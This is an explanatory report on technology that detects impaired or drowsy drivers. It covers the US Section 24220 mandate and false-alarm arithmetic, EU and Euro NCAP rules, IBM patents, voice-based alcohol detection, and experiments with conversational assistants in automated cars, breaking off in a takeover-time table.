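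The camera accounted for 36% of the variation in how much people wandered in their lane, compared with 22% for the officers. That figure is more encouraging than the other two if the aim is to find people who are driving badly, which is the first route in Section 24220. Eichelberger and colleagues still conclude that none of their models would be accurate enough without further confirmation.

A camera also has to work out why a driver looks impaired. NHTSA's advance notice of January 2024, an early step at which an agency asks questions before it drafts a rule, covered alcohol, drowsiness and distraction, and NHTSA listed telling them apart as an unsolved problem. It matters because the remedies differ. A distracted driver needs a prompt, a sleepy one needs a bed, and neither should find that her car has classified her as drunk. (Researchers have also tried to detect alcohol in the driver's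 voice, which the next section takes up.)

### What 99.9% accuracy would mean

NHTSA's main argument against moving quickly is that drunk trips are so rare that even a very accurate detector would mostly test sober drivers. Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year, and there are about 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving, or roughly one for every 1,800 trips.

A detector that is right 99.9% of the time for both sober and drunk drivers would miss 127,000 of the 127 million drunk trips. It would also wrongly flag 227 million of the nearly 227 billion sober trips. Of its roughly 354 million alarms, 127 million, or 36%, would be correct. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of accuracy.

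| Accuracy, sober and drunk alike | Sober trips flagged per year | Drunk trips missed per year | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.27 billion | 1.27 million | 5% |
| 99.9% | 227 million | 127,000 | 36% |
| 99.99% | 23 million | 12,700 | 85% |
| 99.999% | 2.3 million | 1,270 | 98% |

NHTSA estimates that a system with 99.9% accuracy would make "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, well below 227 million, but it doesn't show its calculation. Its range would fit an accuracy between 99.99% and 99.999%, so NHTSA may have applied the error rate to only some trips or misplaced a decimal point.

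The inputs are rough too. The number of trips comes from a 2022 survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, and the number of drunk-driving episodes is an estimate for 2020 by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The two surveys count different things, since one episode might include several trips, and 2020 was an unusual year for both drinking and driving. Even if drunk trips were three times as common, only 63% of the alarms at 99.9% accuracy would be right.

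A more serious weakness is the assumption that every sober trip carries the same risk of a false alarm. This is almost certainly wrong for a breath sensor. Most drivers have no alcohol in their blood, and a sensor that sometimes reads 0.07 as 0.08 should very rarely read zero as 0.08. It would give far fewer than 227 million false alarms, mainly to people who had been drinking but were under the limit. The assumption suits a camera better, because a tired, ill or elderly driver who has not been drinking may have the same drooping eyelids as a drunk one.

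The 227 million false alarms a year would average about one per licensed driver in the country, but they would not be spread evenly. A driver whose eyes the camera persistently misreads might get one every week.

Checking each camera alarm with a second sensor would greatly reduce false alarms. If the camera and the second sensor were each 99% accurate and made their mistakes independently, 85% of the final alarms would be right, though the two together would miss about 2.5 million drunk trips. The obvious second check is a breath sensor, and a voice assistant could politely ask the driver to breathe towards it. But the law requires the system to detect impairment "passively", and it's unclear whether a system that asks only drivers it has already flagged would qualify.

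### Before the car moves and after

If a car detects alcohol before it sets off, it can stay parked, which NHTSA considers likely to be an effective response. This may annoy or strand the driver, but it leaves nobody in the road. Once the car is moving, NHTSA worries that stopping in the lane could lead another vehicle to hit it, as happened to the stationary cars in both Ford crashes, or could leave a drunk person alone in an unfamiliar place.

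A check at the start of a drive can miss a drunk driver because alcohol takes time to reach the blood. In the DADSS trials, people who drank a large dose within ten minutes felt most drunk about 50 minutes after they began. Someone who has a last double at closing time and leaves at once can pass an accurate test in the car park and be over the limit on the motorway. The breath sensor samples continuously, so it could detect the rise. But an ordinary car can't take over from a driver it has found unfit, which is the worst of the four cases set out earlier.

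A false alarm also does more harm once the car is moving. Before departure it makes a sober person late, but at 70 mph it might make her car slow down in traffic for no reason visible to the drivers behind her. So the system needs to be more certain during a trip than before it, and a camera that judges behaviour behind the wheel has little evidence until the trip has begun.

This leaves milder responses, such as a warning, a speed cap, or a message that the car won't restart once parked. NHTSA is at an early stage with warnings, the mildest of these. In a follow-up to a December 2025 notice, it sought approval to study designs for a dashboard light that would tell drivers about the alcohol system. A separate simulator study, announced in June 2026, will test a monitor that combines gaze with heart rate and vehicle handling. The study's 48 participants will recite strings of numbers as a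 distraction, according to National Law Review's *NHTSA Initiates the Process for a Contextual Driver Monitoring System Study* (2026), so it is more relevant to attention than to drinking.

### The argument over the "kill switch"

MADD and the NTSB support the mandate, which is meant to reduce deaths from impaired driving. Crashes involving a driver with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08% or higher killed 12,429 people in the United States in 2023, about 30% of all road deaths. For 2024, NHTSA counted 11,904, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Links Impaired-Driving Enforcement to Laken Riley Act* (2026). MADD cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that the technology would save more than 10,000 lives a year. That is about 84% of the 2024 deaths, so the estimate assumes that nearly every car has a system that nearly always works. Because cars stay on the road for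 well over a decade, the benefit would build slowly.

NHTSA's own figures support MADD's case more than NHTSA acknowledges. It values the deaths from alcohol-impaired crashes at about $165 billion for 2023, or roughly $1,300 for each of 127 million drunk-driving episodes. A detector with 99.9% accuracy would raise 1.8 false alarms for every correct one, so preventing the drunk trips would be worth it if each false alarm cost a sober driver less than about $700. Most would, because a delayed trip to the shops costs little, though being unable to drive a sick child to hospital could cost far more. This calculation assumes that the drunk driver goes home by taxi instead of borrowing another car, and that alcohol caused all the deaths. It also applies only to alarms before departure, because a false alarm that stops a car on a motorway could kill someone. Even so, it suggests that an alarm that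 is usually wrong might still be worth having, which NHTSA does not consider when it argues from the number of errors.

The public may not accept it. Fix (2026), in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*, a column for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, argues that error-prone technology could strand sober drivers and notes that NHTSA has not proposed a rule after nearly five years. Opponents in Congress also object on grounds of privacy and due process, CBT News reported. The due-process objection is presumably that courts now order an interlock after a conviction, whereas under Section 24220 every driver's car would assess her on every trip, with no hearing and no obvious way to appeal.

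The law does not provide for anyone outside the car to turn it off, although the phrase "kill switch" suggests otherwise. MADD (2026) lists remote shutdown, GPS tracking, and access to driver data by the police or anybody else among the things Section 24220 does not authorise. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* also rejects the rumour that new cars are about to have such a device.

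On privacy, the critics have a better point than MADD's list suggests. Section 24220 doesn't authorise carmakers to share data, but it sets no limits on what they may do with records of their customers' drinking. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission took action against General Motors for sharing data on drivers' location and driving behaviour without proper consent. Some of that data reached insurers. Insurers, employers and divorce lawyers might be even more interested in a log of alcohol readings. NHTSA has said that privacy is critical to the design and asked the public how to protect it, and MADD has offered to work with opponents on stronger protections. A rule requiring cars to delete each reading after use would answer most of the objection.

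On 22 January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against an amendment by Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, that would have stopped any spending on Section 24220. According to NOLN's *Effort to Block Impaired-Driving Tech Fails* (2026), 57 Republicans joined 211 Democrats in opposing it. In June, the House Appropriations Committee adopted a similar block by 33 votes to 26, as Breitbart News' *Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision* reported. Its sponsors were two Republicans and a Democrat, and under their text the Secretary "may study" the technology. The committee then approved the whole spending bill, but the block will bind NHTSA only if it is in the final law.

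A repeal could also come through the highway bill meant to succeed the 2021 act. *Amendment Offered by Mr. Burlison of Missouri* (Burlison, 2026), drafted in May 2026, contains a one-sentence repeal. The highway bill was still not law after the November elections, and *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reported that the Democrat likely to lead the House transport committee didn't plan to restart it from scratch. Section 24220 therefore remained in force in late 2026, but regulators had not proposed a rule to implement it.

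### Europe warns and leaves the driver in charge

The European Union started with a smaller requirement, which is already in force. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), every new car sold since July 2024 must have a "driver drowsiness and attention warning". The system looks for signs of fatigue and warns the driver, who can ignore it. It doesn't slow the car or take over the driving.

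The European Commission describes the system as one that recognises driving or steering patterns typical of a tired driver. Carmakers had been selling such systems for years. *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*, by the British transport research company TRL, traces them back to a Volvo system that used a forward-facing camera to detect drifting in the lane. Many later systems monitor the driver's steering, often together with journey length and time of day.

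The car must warn the driver at level 8 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, when staying awake takes some effort, and may warn her at level 7. The system switches on above 70 km/h. According to the text circulated by the Council of the European Union, it must work by day and by night, at least on multi-lane roads with visible lane markings.

To pass the validation test, the system has to detect, on average, only around 40% of the occasions when drivers reach the threshold. No American regulator could let a car disable itself on that standard, but it is tolerable for a warning, because a missed warning leaves the driver no worse off than in a car without the system, and a false one irritates her only briefly. The risk is that after too many false warnings she will learn to ignore the chime.

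A warning at level 8 also comes late, because a driver who is struggling to stay awake has probably been driving badly for some time and may have stopped noticing. Self-ratings are a questionable measure of drowsiness. Optalert's *How to Validate a Driver Drowsiness Detection System* argues that developers who validate against the scale are measuring the wrong thing. Optalert has an interest in this claim because it sells a rival measure based on blinks, but the regulation does accept other measures if the manufacturer can show that they are valid.

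The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) set out a second rule, which covers distraction. At 50 km/h and above, the car must warn the driver after she has looked at areas such as her lap or the lower part of the dashboard for about 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is six seconds. The rule is stricter than Ford's limit, but it too would have missed the San Antonio driver's short glances in the last seconds before the crash.

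European law also restricts how these systems handle data, which Section 24220 leaves open. Under the parent regulation, both warning systems may keep only the data they need to work, must keep it inside the car's closed system, must delete it immediately after processing and may not make it available to third parties. These rules are easier to follow for a warning, which lasts seconds. A car that refuses to start would need to keep some record of the reason, at least so that an owner who was wrongly stranded could complain.

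The EU's rules on alcohol require much less than Congress did. New cars must have a standard connection to which a garage can attach an interlock, but they do not have to detect whether the driver has been drinking. The EU leaves that to the police, which avoids the base-rate problem.

### What Euro NCAP rewards

Euro NCAP, the European ratings body, has started to set criteria for responses that fall between warning the driver and preventing the car from moving. The criteria are voluntary, but a car that doesn't meet them is unlikely to get five stars. Euro NCAP's 2026 tests expect a car to detect drowsiness no later than when the driver's level on the Karolinska scale exceeds 7. Optalert says this is earlier than EU law requires. The scale uses whole numbers, so the first level above 7 is 8, and the difference may lie mainly in how testers treat averages.

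In a larger change, Euro NCAP now treats impaired driving as a separate category and is due to award points for detecting it from mid-2026. Its draft protocol (Euro NCAP, 2024) allows the car to respond with a warning, an intervention or both. One response is a "high sensitivity mode", in which emergency braking, lane support and similar systems act earlier than usual to compensate for the driver's impairment.

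This mode works better than a chime or an immobiliser when detection is uncertain. A misjudged sober driver would notice only that the car brakes a little sooner than she expects, so the detector doesn't need to be close to 99.9% accurate. A drunk driver gets help with her slowed reactions at any point in the trip, and nobody has to stop in a live lane. But the drunk driver stays on the road, perhaps for another hour, and no published study appears to have measured how much early braking reduces her risk over that time.

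In America, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also plans, by 2030, to count features that address risks such as impaired driving towards its top award, and NHTSA is considering adding technology that addresses impaired driving to its own consumer ratings. Carmakers that want high ratings may therefore fit some form of alcohol detection before NHTSA requires it, which would at least give NHTSA production cars to use in developing its test.

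## Designs that let the car judge who is fit to drive

Euro NCAP and NHTSA have left carmakers to work out how a car could tell that its driver is impaired. Engineers proposed methods long before either body asked for them, and one of the earliest relied on conversation.

### A conversation that doubles as a test

In 1998 IBM applied for a patent on a system that would keep a driver awake by talking to him and look for signs of sleepiness in his replies. The text, *Sleep prevention dialog based car system* (Google Patents), criticises an existing alarm, worn in a hat, that sounds when the driver's head tips forward, because he may have lost control of the car several moments before that.

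The software uses a stored profile of the driver's age, family, tastes and hobbies, so it might ask how long he has been married. It can also play a song by a favourite artist or interrupt with a news clip. When he seems tired, it says something unexpected, such as a false report that the stock market has fallen 500 points, followed by an apology for the joke.

To choose such a remark, the software first selects a set of probable, grammatical replies, because a very unlikely one may be nonsense. A reply that follows naturally from the driver's last remark is coherent but dull, so the software then picks the reply in that set whose meaning is hardest to predict from what the driver just said, measured as conditional entropy.

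The system measures each of the driver's answers in three ways. A clock times the gap between the prompt and the reply, which the software classes as short, middle or long. One module compares what the driver said with stored examples of possible answers and grades it from "very good" to "bad". Another compares the pitch, loudness, breathing and vagueness of the driver's voice with recordings of the same driver in known conditions, such as in the morning or just before bed.

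The software calculates a weighted sum of the three results. If the total is good, the conversation continues naturally, and if it is middling, the software changes the topic. When the software only suspects a problem, it adjusts its questions to check. If the driver seems to be falling asleep, the car sounds an alarm or blows cold air at him, and it can alert an outside service if he still doesn't respond properly.

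IBM also suggests that the system could detect alcohol or drugs "in this manner as well", but offers no experiment to support that. Slow answers do not necessarily mean that the driver is sleepy. A driver joining a busy motorway should take longer to say how long he has been married, and an alert driver may be bored by the question. The software also treats poor speech recognition as a possible sign of sleepiness, so it could always judge a driver to be tired if it handles his accent badly.

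### Comparing the driver with the car

The 1998 design assumes that the driver has to keep driving. By 2015 IBM's inventors were working on self-driving cars, so they could ask whether the car or the driver should be in control. *Controlling driving modes of self-driving vehicles* (Gordon, Kozloski and colleagues, 2017) describes a patented method that starts when sensors find a fault in the car, such as a failed headlamp, worn tyres or faulty brakes. The computer estimates how well it and the driver could each drive with that fault, and gives control to whichever scores higher.

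The driver's score can come from his record of driving with the same fault, including his accidents and fuel economy. It can also come from his traits, so someone whose licence bars him from driving at night would score badly when a headlamp fails. The computer can also look up the accident records of other drivers who share enough of his characteristics.

Giving control to whichever of the car and driver scores higher can be unsafe when both scores are low. If safe driving needs a score of 0.5, and the car scores 0.3 and the driver 0.4, the basic method would hand control to a driver who can't drive safely. One of the patent's additional claims sets a minimum score for both. If neither reaches it, the computer takes control and stops the car.

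This was an early answer to the worst of the four cases above, in which neither the car nor the driver can continue. However, it relies on a computer that has just failed its own test to stop the car. That may still be the better choice, since braking in lane takes less skill than driving on. But with faulty brakes or no visible lane markings, the computer may handle the stop badly.

The other difficulty is that these scores mostly describe what a driver is usually like. A careful driver with a clean record would keep a high score after four glasses of wine. IBM described the idea more broadly when it announced the patent in March 2017. According to Popular Science's *IBM could have a solution to one of self-driving cars’ biggest problems*, sensors would also monitor the driver's heart rate, gaze and attention. James Kozloski, one of the inventors, gave the example of a driver who has just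 braked hard to avoid a child. The car would detect that he was shaken and suggest driving itself until he had calmed down.

Aaron Steinfeld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the magazine that the tricky transfer is the one from computer to person. A driver whose mind has wandered in a traffic jam looks much like one who is paying attention. The Philadelphia crash later showed that this resemblance can be dangerous.

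A companion application under the same title, also by Gordon, Kozloski and colleagues (2017), covers a car that takes control away from an "unqualified" driver. Its claims list reasons that a computer could check fairly easily:

- a message arriving on a phone in the car;
- missing prescription glasses, or no sunglasses when driving towards a bright light;
- no valid licence;
- an accident or a deployed airbag;
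- too little experience of the current road conditions.

None of the claims mentions alcohol or sleepiness. The list shows that a licence is much easier to verify than a state of mind. It is also very broad, because receiving a text would make a driver unqualified.

A patent in the same family as IBM's designs, Gordon, Kozloski and colleagues' *Controlling Driving Modes of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2023), now belongs to a company called Slingshot IOT. It applies the comparison of driver and car to road conditions caused by weather. Tesla asked the US patent office to review this patent and others after another company, Granite Vehicle Ventures, sued Tesla for infringement in December 2024. The office refused because it expected a trial first. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Tesla asks the Supreme Court to let courts review such refusals, and gives the new trial date as June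 2028. The case may settle who owns the idea of comparing driver and car, but it will not show whether the comparison works.

### ADAS&ME: sensing the driver in cars, trucks and buses

The European Union funded a more practical attempt, ADAS&ME, which ran from September 2016 to February 2020 and aimed to combine driver monitoring with automation from Level 1 to Level 4. CORDIS's *Adaptive ADAS to support incapacitated drivers*, a summary in the EU's database of research projects, lists the states the team wanted to detect, which were sleepiness, stress, inattention, emotions, heat fatigue, fainting and rest, but not alcohol intoxication.

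The project put sensors in the seat, steering wheel and dashboard of cars and trucks, and in motorcyclists' protective clothing. Photopoulos reported that it used eye trackers, heart-rate monitors and analysis of changes in the voice. Anna Anund, whose team in Sweden worked on the project, wanted the detectors to adapt to each person. Heart-rate variability differs with age and sex, for example, so the system might use the driver's state at the start of a trip as its reference. That works only if the driver starts out in a normal state, and Anund pointed out that many drivers are unfit from the beginning.

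Control could pass from the driver to the vehicle or back. The software combined the driver's state with traffic, weather and a detailed map, then chose a warning or an intervention according to how serious the situation was. In one scenario, a driver is using her phone on a motorway when the car ahead brakes sharply, and her car takes over the braking. In another, a motorcycle detects that its rider has fainted, switches on the hazard lights, slows down and pulls over. A long-haul truck would drive itself while its driver rested, according to CORDIS's *Taking control of the wheel for stressed and exhausted drivers*.

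The bus was the most modest of the seven use cases and perhaps the most useful. Anund's team found that about 40% of city bus drivers had to fight to stay awake at least two to four times a month. The automation would help with the difficult task of docking at bus stops, and the driver would remain in charge. Giving a tired driver this help is much easier than judging whether she is too tired to drive.

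The ADAS&ME project showed its cars, truck, motorcycles and bus at a final event near Barcelona on 3 December 2019, according to Connected Automated Driving's *A video presents uses cases of ADAS&ME project*. The CORDIS summary describes the architecture, six rounds of data collection and plans for evaluation, but gives no error rates for the detectors. The demonstrations therefore show that the parts could work together in one vehicle, but give little evidence of how often the system would hand control to an unfit driver.

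A later EU project, HADRIAN, equipped three vehicles with interfaces that adapt to the driver's state and tested them with 32 participants. CORDIS reports that they can make transitions safer and increase trust. The finding about trust is more believable than the one about safety, because dangerous transitions are rare and 32 people would probably encounter few of them.

### What alcohol and sleepiness do to speech

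Speech is an attractive source of evidence because many cars already have a microphone, and because alcohol disturbs the planning, breathing and fine control of dozens of muscles needed to produce a sentence. Hollien and colleagues (2001), in *Effects of ethanol intoxication on speech suprasegmentals*, found that as volunteers became drunker, they spoke more slowly and at a higher pitch and stumbled over more words, but their loudness changed little. Alcohol can also alter consonants, making an "s" sound more like "sh".

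Sleepy people also tend to speak slowly, with longer pauses and less precise consonants. Their intonation often flattens as muscle tension falls. Pitch might therefore help distinguish a drunk driver from a sleepy one, but a driver late at night may well be both drunk and sleepy.

After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Johnson, Pisoni and Bernacki (1990), in *Do voice recordings reveal whether a person is intoxicated?*, compared the captain's radio messages from before, around and after the accident. He had spoken more slowly around the time of the grounding and made errors consistent with drinking. But tiredness or stress could also have affected his speech, since it was shortly after midnight and his ship had just hit a reef.

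### How accurate the voice tests are

The main collection of drunk speech is the Alcohol Language Corpus (Schiel, Heinrich and Barfüßer, 2012). It contains recordings of 162 German speakers, first after drinking and then sober at least two weeks later. Breath and blood tests measured each speaker's alcohol level, which ranged from about 0.03% to 0.175%. The speakers sat in parked cars, where they read aloud, answered questions and gave commands a driver might give a car.

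In 2011 the organisers of Interspeech, a yearly conference on speech technology, used these recordings for a competition. Entrants had to decide from a single utterance whether the speaker's blood alcohol was above 0.05%. A second contest used recordings of 99 sleep-deprived people, some made in a car and others in lecture rooms. The organisers averaged each speaker's own rating on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale with those of two observers, and counted the speaker as sleepy if the result was above 7.5.

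Each entry's score was its unweighted average recall, the average of the share of impaired clips and the share of unimpaired clips that it classified correctly. A program that calls everyone sober scores 50%, the same as guessing.

Two newer studies of alcohol suggest very different conclusions. In *Audio-based Deep Learning Algorithm to Identify Alcohol Inebriation*, Bonela and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on 12-second clips from the same German recordings. In *Detection of Alcohol Intoxication Using Voice Features*, Suffoletto and colleagues (2023) had 18 people read a tongue twister before drinking and then every hour for up to seven hours.

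| Test | Speakers | What the program had to detect | Score | Recorded in a car? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 contest, best alcohol entry | German corpus | Above 0.05%, from one utterance | 70.5% | Yes, parked |
| 2011 contest, best sleepiness entry | 99 | Above 7.5 on the Karolinska scale | 71.7% | Some |
| Bonela and colleagues | 162 | 0.05% or more, from 12 seconds | 68.1% | Yes, parked |
| Suffoletto and colleagues | 18 | Above 0.08%, against the person's sober voice | 98% (accuracy) | No |

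More than a decade of progress in machine learning seems to have made little difference on the German recordings. The neural network still misclassified about three clips in ten, although it scored about 76% on speakers above 0.12%. Drunk trips are so rare that, at that error rate, nearly every alarm would be false, as with cameras.

The 98% result came from a much easier task. The program compared each person's speech with their own sober voice, on a set text, in a quiet laboratory. The sober recording always came first, so anything else that changed over the session, such as tiredness or practice at the tongue twister, could have helped the program tell the recordings apart. The test included only 18 people, so there is no way to know how the program would do on the driving population.

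Alcohol and sleepiness are considerably easier to detect with more speech. In *Medium-term speaker states*, a review of the 2011 contest, Schuller and colleagues (2014) combined the entrants' programs and pooled their results over time. Accuracy reached up to 91% for alcohol and 75% for sleepiness. This suggests that a car could learn a fair amount from a talkative driver but very little from one who only says "navigate home".

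Sleepiness has proved harder to detect from speech than alcohol. In a 2019 contest to predict speakers' sleepiness ratings, the winner's predictions had a correlation of less than 0.4 with the actual ratings. For *Prediction of Sleepiness Ratings from Voice by Man and Machine* (2020), Huckvale, Beke and Ikushima asked people to rate samples of the same recordings. The listeners' ratings reached a correlation of about 0.7, so the voices did contain information about sleepiness. They blamed the contest's low scores on the data, in which differences between sleepy and alert speech were mixed up with differences between speakers.

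### Who a voice test would misjudge

The obvious remedy is to compare each driver's voice with an earlier recording of her own, as IBM proposed in 1998. That recording must be made when she is known to be sober and rested. If an owner sets up her new car after drinking at lunch, the car will treat her voice in that state as normal. Borrowed and hired cars would have no baseline for the driver, and the car of somebody who drives only after drinking would have no sober one.

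A speech test without a personal baseline is likely to be unfair to people whose ordinary speech resembles drunk speech. A stroke or Parkinson's disease can slur consonants, and stammering causes hesitations that a program may associate with alcohol. A baseline helps these drivers if their condition is stable, but it doesn't help someone whose voice has temporarily changed because of a heavy cold.

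Accents cause a related problem, because a program trained on German speakers may treat an unfamiliar rhythm or vowel as a sign of drunkenness. Evidence from speech recognition suggests that the risk is real. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from five companies, including IBM, and found that they got 35% of words wrong for Black American speakers and 19% for white ones. Recognition has improved since, but a car that took poor recognition as a sign of sleepiness, as the 1998 design does, would have given Black drivers extra alarms.

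People automatically speak louder and at a higher pitch over background noise, and higher pitch is one of the main signs of drinking. At 130 km/h with the radio on, a sober driver's voice would therefore shift in the direction the program associates with alcohol, an effect that a parked car doesn't reproduce. Sober people often drive because a passenger has been drinking, and the microphone may pick up that passenger's voice too.

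A voice test cannot assess drivers who hardly speak unless the car starts a conversation, and silence can mean sleep, concentration or a dislike of talking to cars. Treating silence as suspicious would penalise quiet drivers, while ignoring it would let a drunk driver avoid the test by not speaking. Voice is therefore better suited to supporting another sensor than to deciding on its own whether someone may drive.

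### What "I'm ready" is worth

The simplest way to use a voice is to ask the driver whether she can take over and believe her answer. Feng's example of the paused film illustrates that this answer is ambiguous, and Feng argues that a glance prompted by the car is ambiguous too. A driver who looks at the blocked lane unprompted has probably noticed that something is wrong. If the car told her to look, she may only be complying, and the camera records the same gaze either way.

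Bayes' rule shows how much weaker the prompted glance is as evidence. The car should calculate how much more likely an observation is from a driver who has understood the road than from one who hasn't. In the table, the car starts with equal probabilities for the two kinds of driver. The percentages in the middle columns are invented for illustration.

| What the car observes | Chance if she has understood | Chance if she has not | Resulting probability that she understands |
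|---|---|---|---|
| She looks at the blocked lane unprompted | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| She looks after the car asks her to | 95% | 85% | 53% |
| She says "I'm ready" when asked | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| She correctly says which of three lanes is open | 95% | 33% | 74% |

The prompted glance and the spoken assurance barely change the estimate because almost everyone gives them. Naming the open lane is more informative because a driver who hasn't looked has to guess. On a two-lane road, she would guess right half the time, and the last figure would fall to 66%.

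Telling a driver to look ahead is a poor test of her readiness, but it may make her understand the road and so make her safer, even though the car can't detect this. Her compliance doesn't prove that she understands. Feng concludes that software that predicts readiness from gaze may still predict correctly where people look while its output becomes less informative about what they have understood. A developer might only need to retrain it on prompted drivers, or might have to add a record of what the car has already said.

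To find out how well a prompted glance or a spoken answer indicates readiness to drive, researchers would have to check it against something the driver can't fake. One established method is to freeze the simulator without warning, blank the screens and ask where the other vehicles were. Another is to let the takeover go ahead and measure how the driver performs. Feng recommends assigning the car's messages at random, with silence as one of the options. Otherwise, a prompt may look effective only because the car used it in easy situations or with responsive drivers. The tests should also include prompting styles and drivers that are new to the software, and should count how often it wrongly classifies someone as ready.

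Such an experiment would measure takeover readiness, but it would not make spoken answers a test of fitness to drive, since a driver over the alcohol limit can usually see which lane is open. The car also cannot rely on asking her whether she is fit to drive, because drinkers often misjudge their own impairment.

A driver's answer may still be useful if she says she is unfit to drive. Few sober, rested people would tell their car that, so an admission is strong evidence, while almost everybody says "I'm fine". A car could reasonably act on an admission and give "I'm fine" almost no weight. Some drivers would say they were unfit just to finish a film, and a Level 3 car nearing roadworks would then have to stop for them. That is a nuisance, but the car would have to make the same stop if they had said nothing.

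## Talking to drivers to keep them awake

A spoken question may wake a driver up even if it tells the car little about her. *Driven to Discussion* (Large, Burnett and colleagues, 2018) cites research in which conversation kept aircrew alert even at the low point of the body clock, and another study in which silence between pilots on long-haul flights could predict falling alertness. The paper's own volunteers most often said they stay alert on a normal journey by talking, either to a passenger or over the phone.

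Researchers have tried to give drivers who are alone in Level 3 cars an artificial passenger to talk to. Large and colleagues at the University of Nottingham started with an actor pretending to be a computer. The latest experiment put a language model in a car that was actually driving itself.

### Why attention might shrink

Malleable attentional resources theory, which Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed in 2002, offers one explanation of why passive fatigue leaves drivers so badly prepared when the car asks for help. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (Cockram, Yu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theory as saying that attention expands when a task demands more and contracts when it demands less. In this theory, a driver with nothing to do has less attention available, whereas a fixed supply would leave plenty to spare.

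Suppose, to use invented numbers, that steering through roadworks takes 60 units of attention, and that a driver who has been steering by hand has 100. After forty minutes of watching the car drive itself, she has only 40, so the same roadworks overload her. If a light conversation had kept her at 70, she could have managed, provided that the conversation stopped when the takeover request came. If it had carried on and used 20 units, she would have had only 50 left and been overloaded.

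The theory does not specify how quickly attention recovers. If it takes a second or two, a loud chime would be enough, but if it takes minutes, the conversation has to start well before the request to take over. The theory is also hard to test because researchers cannot measure the supply of attention directly. They infer it from how well people perform, which is what the theory is meant to explain. It concerns drivers with too little to do, so it gives no reason to think talking would help a driver who slept four hours.

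### An actor in the next room

The Nottingham team's first assistant, "Vid", talked to people who were driving by hand. The study had 23 volunteers according to the paper's methods section, but 20 according to its abstract. Each drove a simulator for two half-hour stretches in the afternoon, when people are naturally less alert, following a car at a steady 68 mph (109 km/h) on a sparse motorway. Vid talked to them on one of the two drives. The researchers introduced Vid as a working prototype from a major carmaker, but it was an actor in a nearby room, who spoke in a slightly computerised voice while a colleague looked up facts and music for him. He would mention a meeting in the driver's calendar or remind her to buy milk, and the conversation developed from there. All the volunteers were surprised to learn afterwards that Vid was a person.

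| Average over the drive, or rating after it | Alone | With Vid |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering within the lane (standard deviation) | 28 cm | 25 cm |
| Time spent looking at the centre of the road | 75.5% | 69.6% |
| Pupil diameter | 2.79 mm | 2.98 mm |
| Sleepiness, from 1 (alert) to 7 (nearly asleep) | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Happiness, from −12 to +12 | 6.8 | 5.3 |

The differences in lane keeping, pupil size and sleepiness were statistically significant, and all three suggest that drivers were more alert with Vid. In *Stimulating Conversation*, an earlier account of the experiment, Large, Burnett and colleagues point out that the two lane-keeping figures fall on either side of a published threshold for impaired driving. The gaze figures also suggest greater alertness, since tired drivers tend to stare at the centre of the road, but that difference narrowly missed significance. Blinking and heart-rate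 variability, two common signs of fatigue, did not change. Drivers were less happy with Vid than without it, and one complained of constant interruptions.

The most striking result has the weakest evidence. Late in the second drive, a pedestrian walked out from behind a car parked on the hard shoulder, towards the traffic. On average, drivers who had Vid on that drive lifted their foot from the accelerator 170 metres before the parked car, while those driving alone did so only after passing it. The researchers had silenced Vid shortly beforehand by faking a lost signal, so the conversation wasn't competing for the driver's attention. But with only about 11 drivers in each group, they judged a statistical test too unreliable to report and gave only the averages. The pedestrian also never stepped into the road, so drivers who kept their foot down may have decided they didn't need to slow.

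### A message every three minutes

*Exploring the benefits of conversing with a digital voice assistant*, by Mahajan, Large and colleagues, then tested conversation in a car that drove itself for about 25 minutes of each 30-minute trip. In the same simulator, set to Level 3, 24 drivers each made one trip with a voice assistant and one without. An experimenter played the assistant's recorded messages, leaving no more than three minutes between them, and most exchanges lasted 30 to 60 seconds. If a driver asked for something that had no recorded reply, the assistant said there was a problem with the network connection.

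The messages were mainly about speed limits, the route, service stations and other traffic, with some music and calendar reminders. The topic seems to matter. Mahajan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers made 30-second phone calls to drivers and asked about crashes they had been in. The calls upset the drivers, who drove worse after taking over.

Without the assistant, the average rating on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale rose from 3.8 before the drive to 6.8 just before the takeover request. With it, the rating rose from 3.9 to 5.5. Six drivers nodded off on the silent drive and none on the drive with the assistant. If the assistant made no difference, each of the six would have been equally likely to nod off on either drive, and the chance that all six did so on the silent drive would be 1 in 64.

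That is good evidence that regular talk keeps people awake for half an hour. The ratings are weaker evidence than the nodding off, because the drivers gave the two later ratings from memory after the trip and knew which trip had included regular talk.

The two Nottingham experiments found opposite effects on workload. Drivers steering by hand rated their workload lower with Vid, which Large and colleagues interpreted as needing less effort to stay awake. Drivers in the automated car rated their workload higher with the assistant, which Mahajan and colleagues interpreted as a sign of alertness. Both interpretations are reasonable, since only the first group had a task to do. But if a rise and a fall both count as success, the workload ratings can't show whether the conversation worked.

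### Did they take over faster?

At the end of each automated stretch, a voice asked the driver to take over, followed by three beeps. The road ahead had a pile of gravel at its edge, clear of the lane, and a red traffic light further on. Mahajan and colleagues counted a driver as ready once she had her hands on the wheel, feet on the pedals and eyes on the road, so her takeover time was the time of the slowest of these three actions. An earlier conference version of the paper, Mahajan, Large and colleagues (2021), gives the average time for each action.

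| Time after the request | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel | 3.2 s | 2.7 s |
| Feet on the pedals | 2.1 s | 2.8 s |
| Eyes on the road | 2.9 s | 3.0 s |

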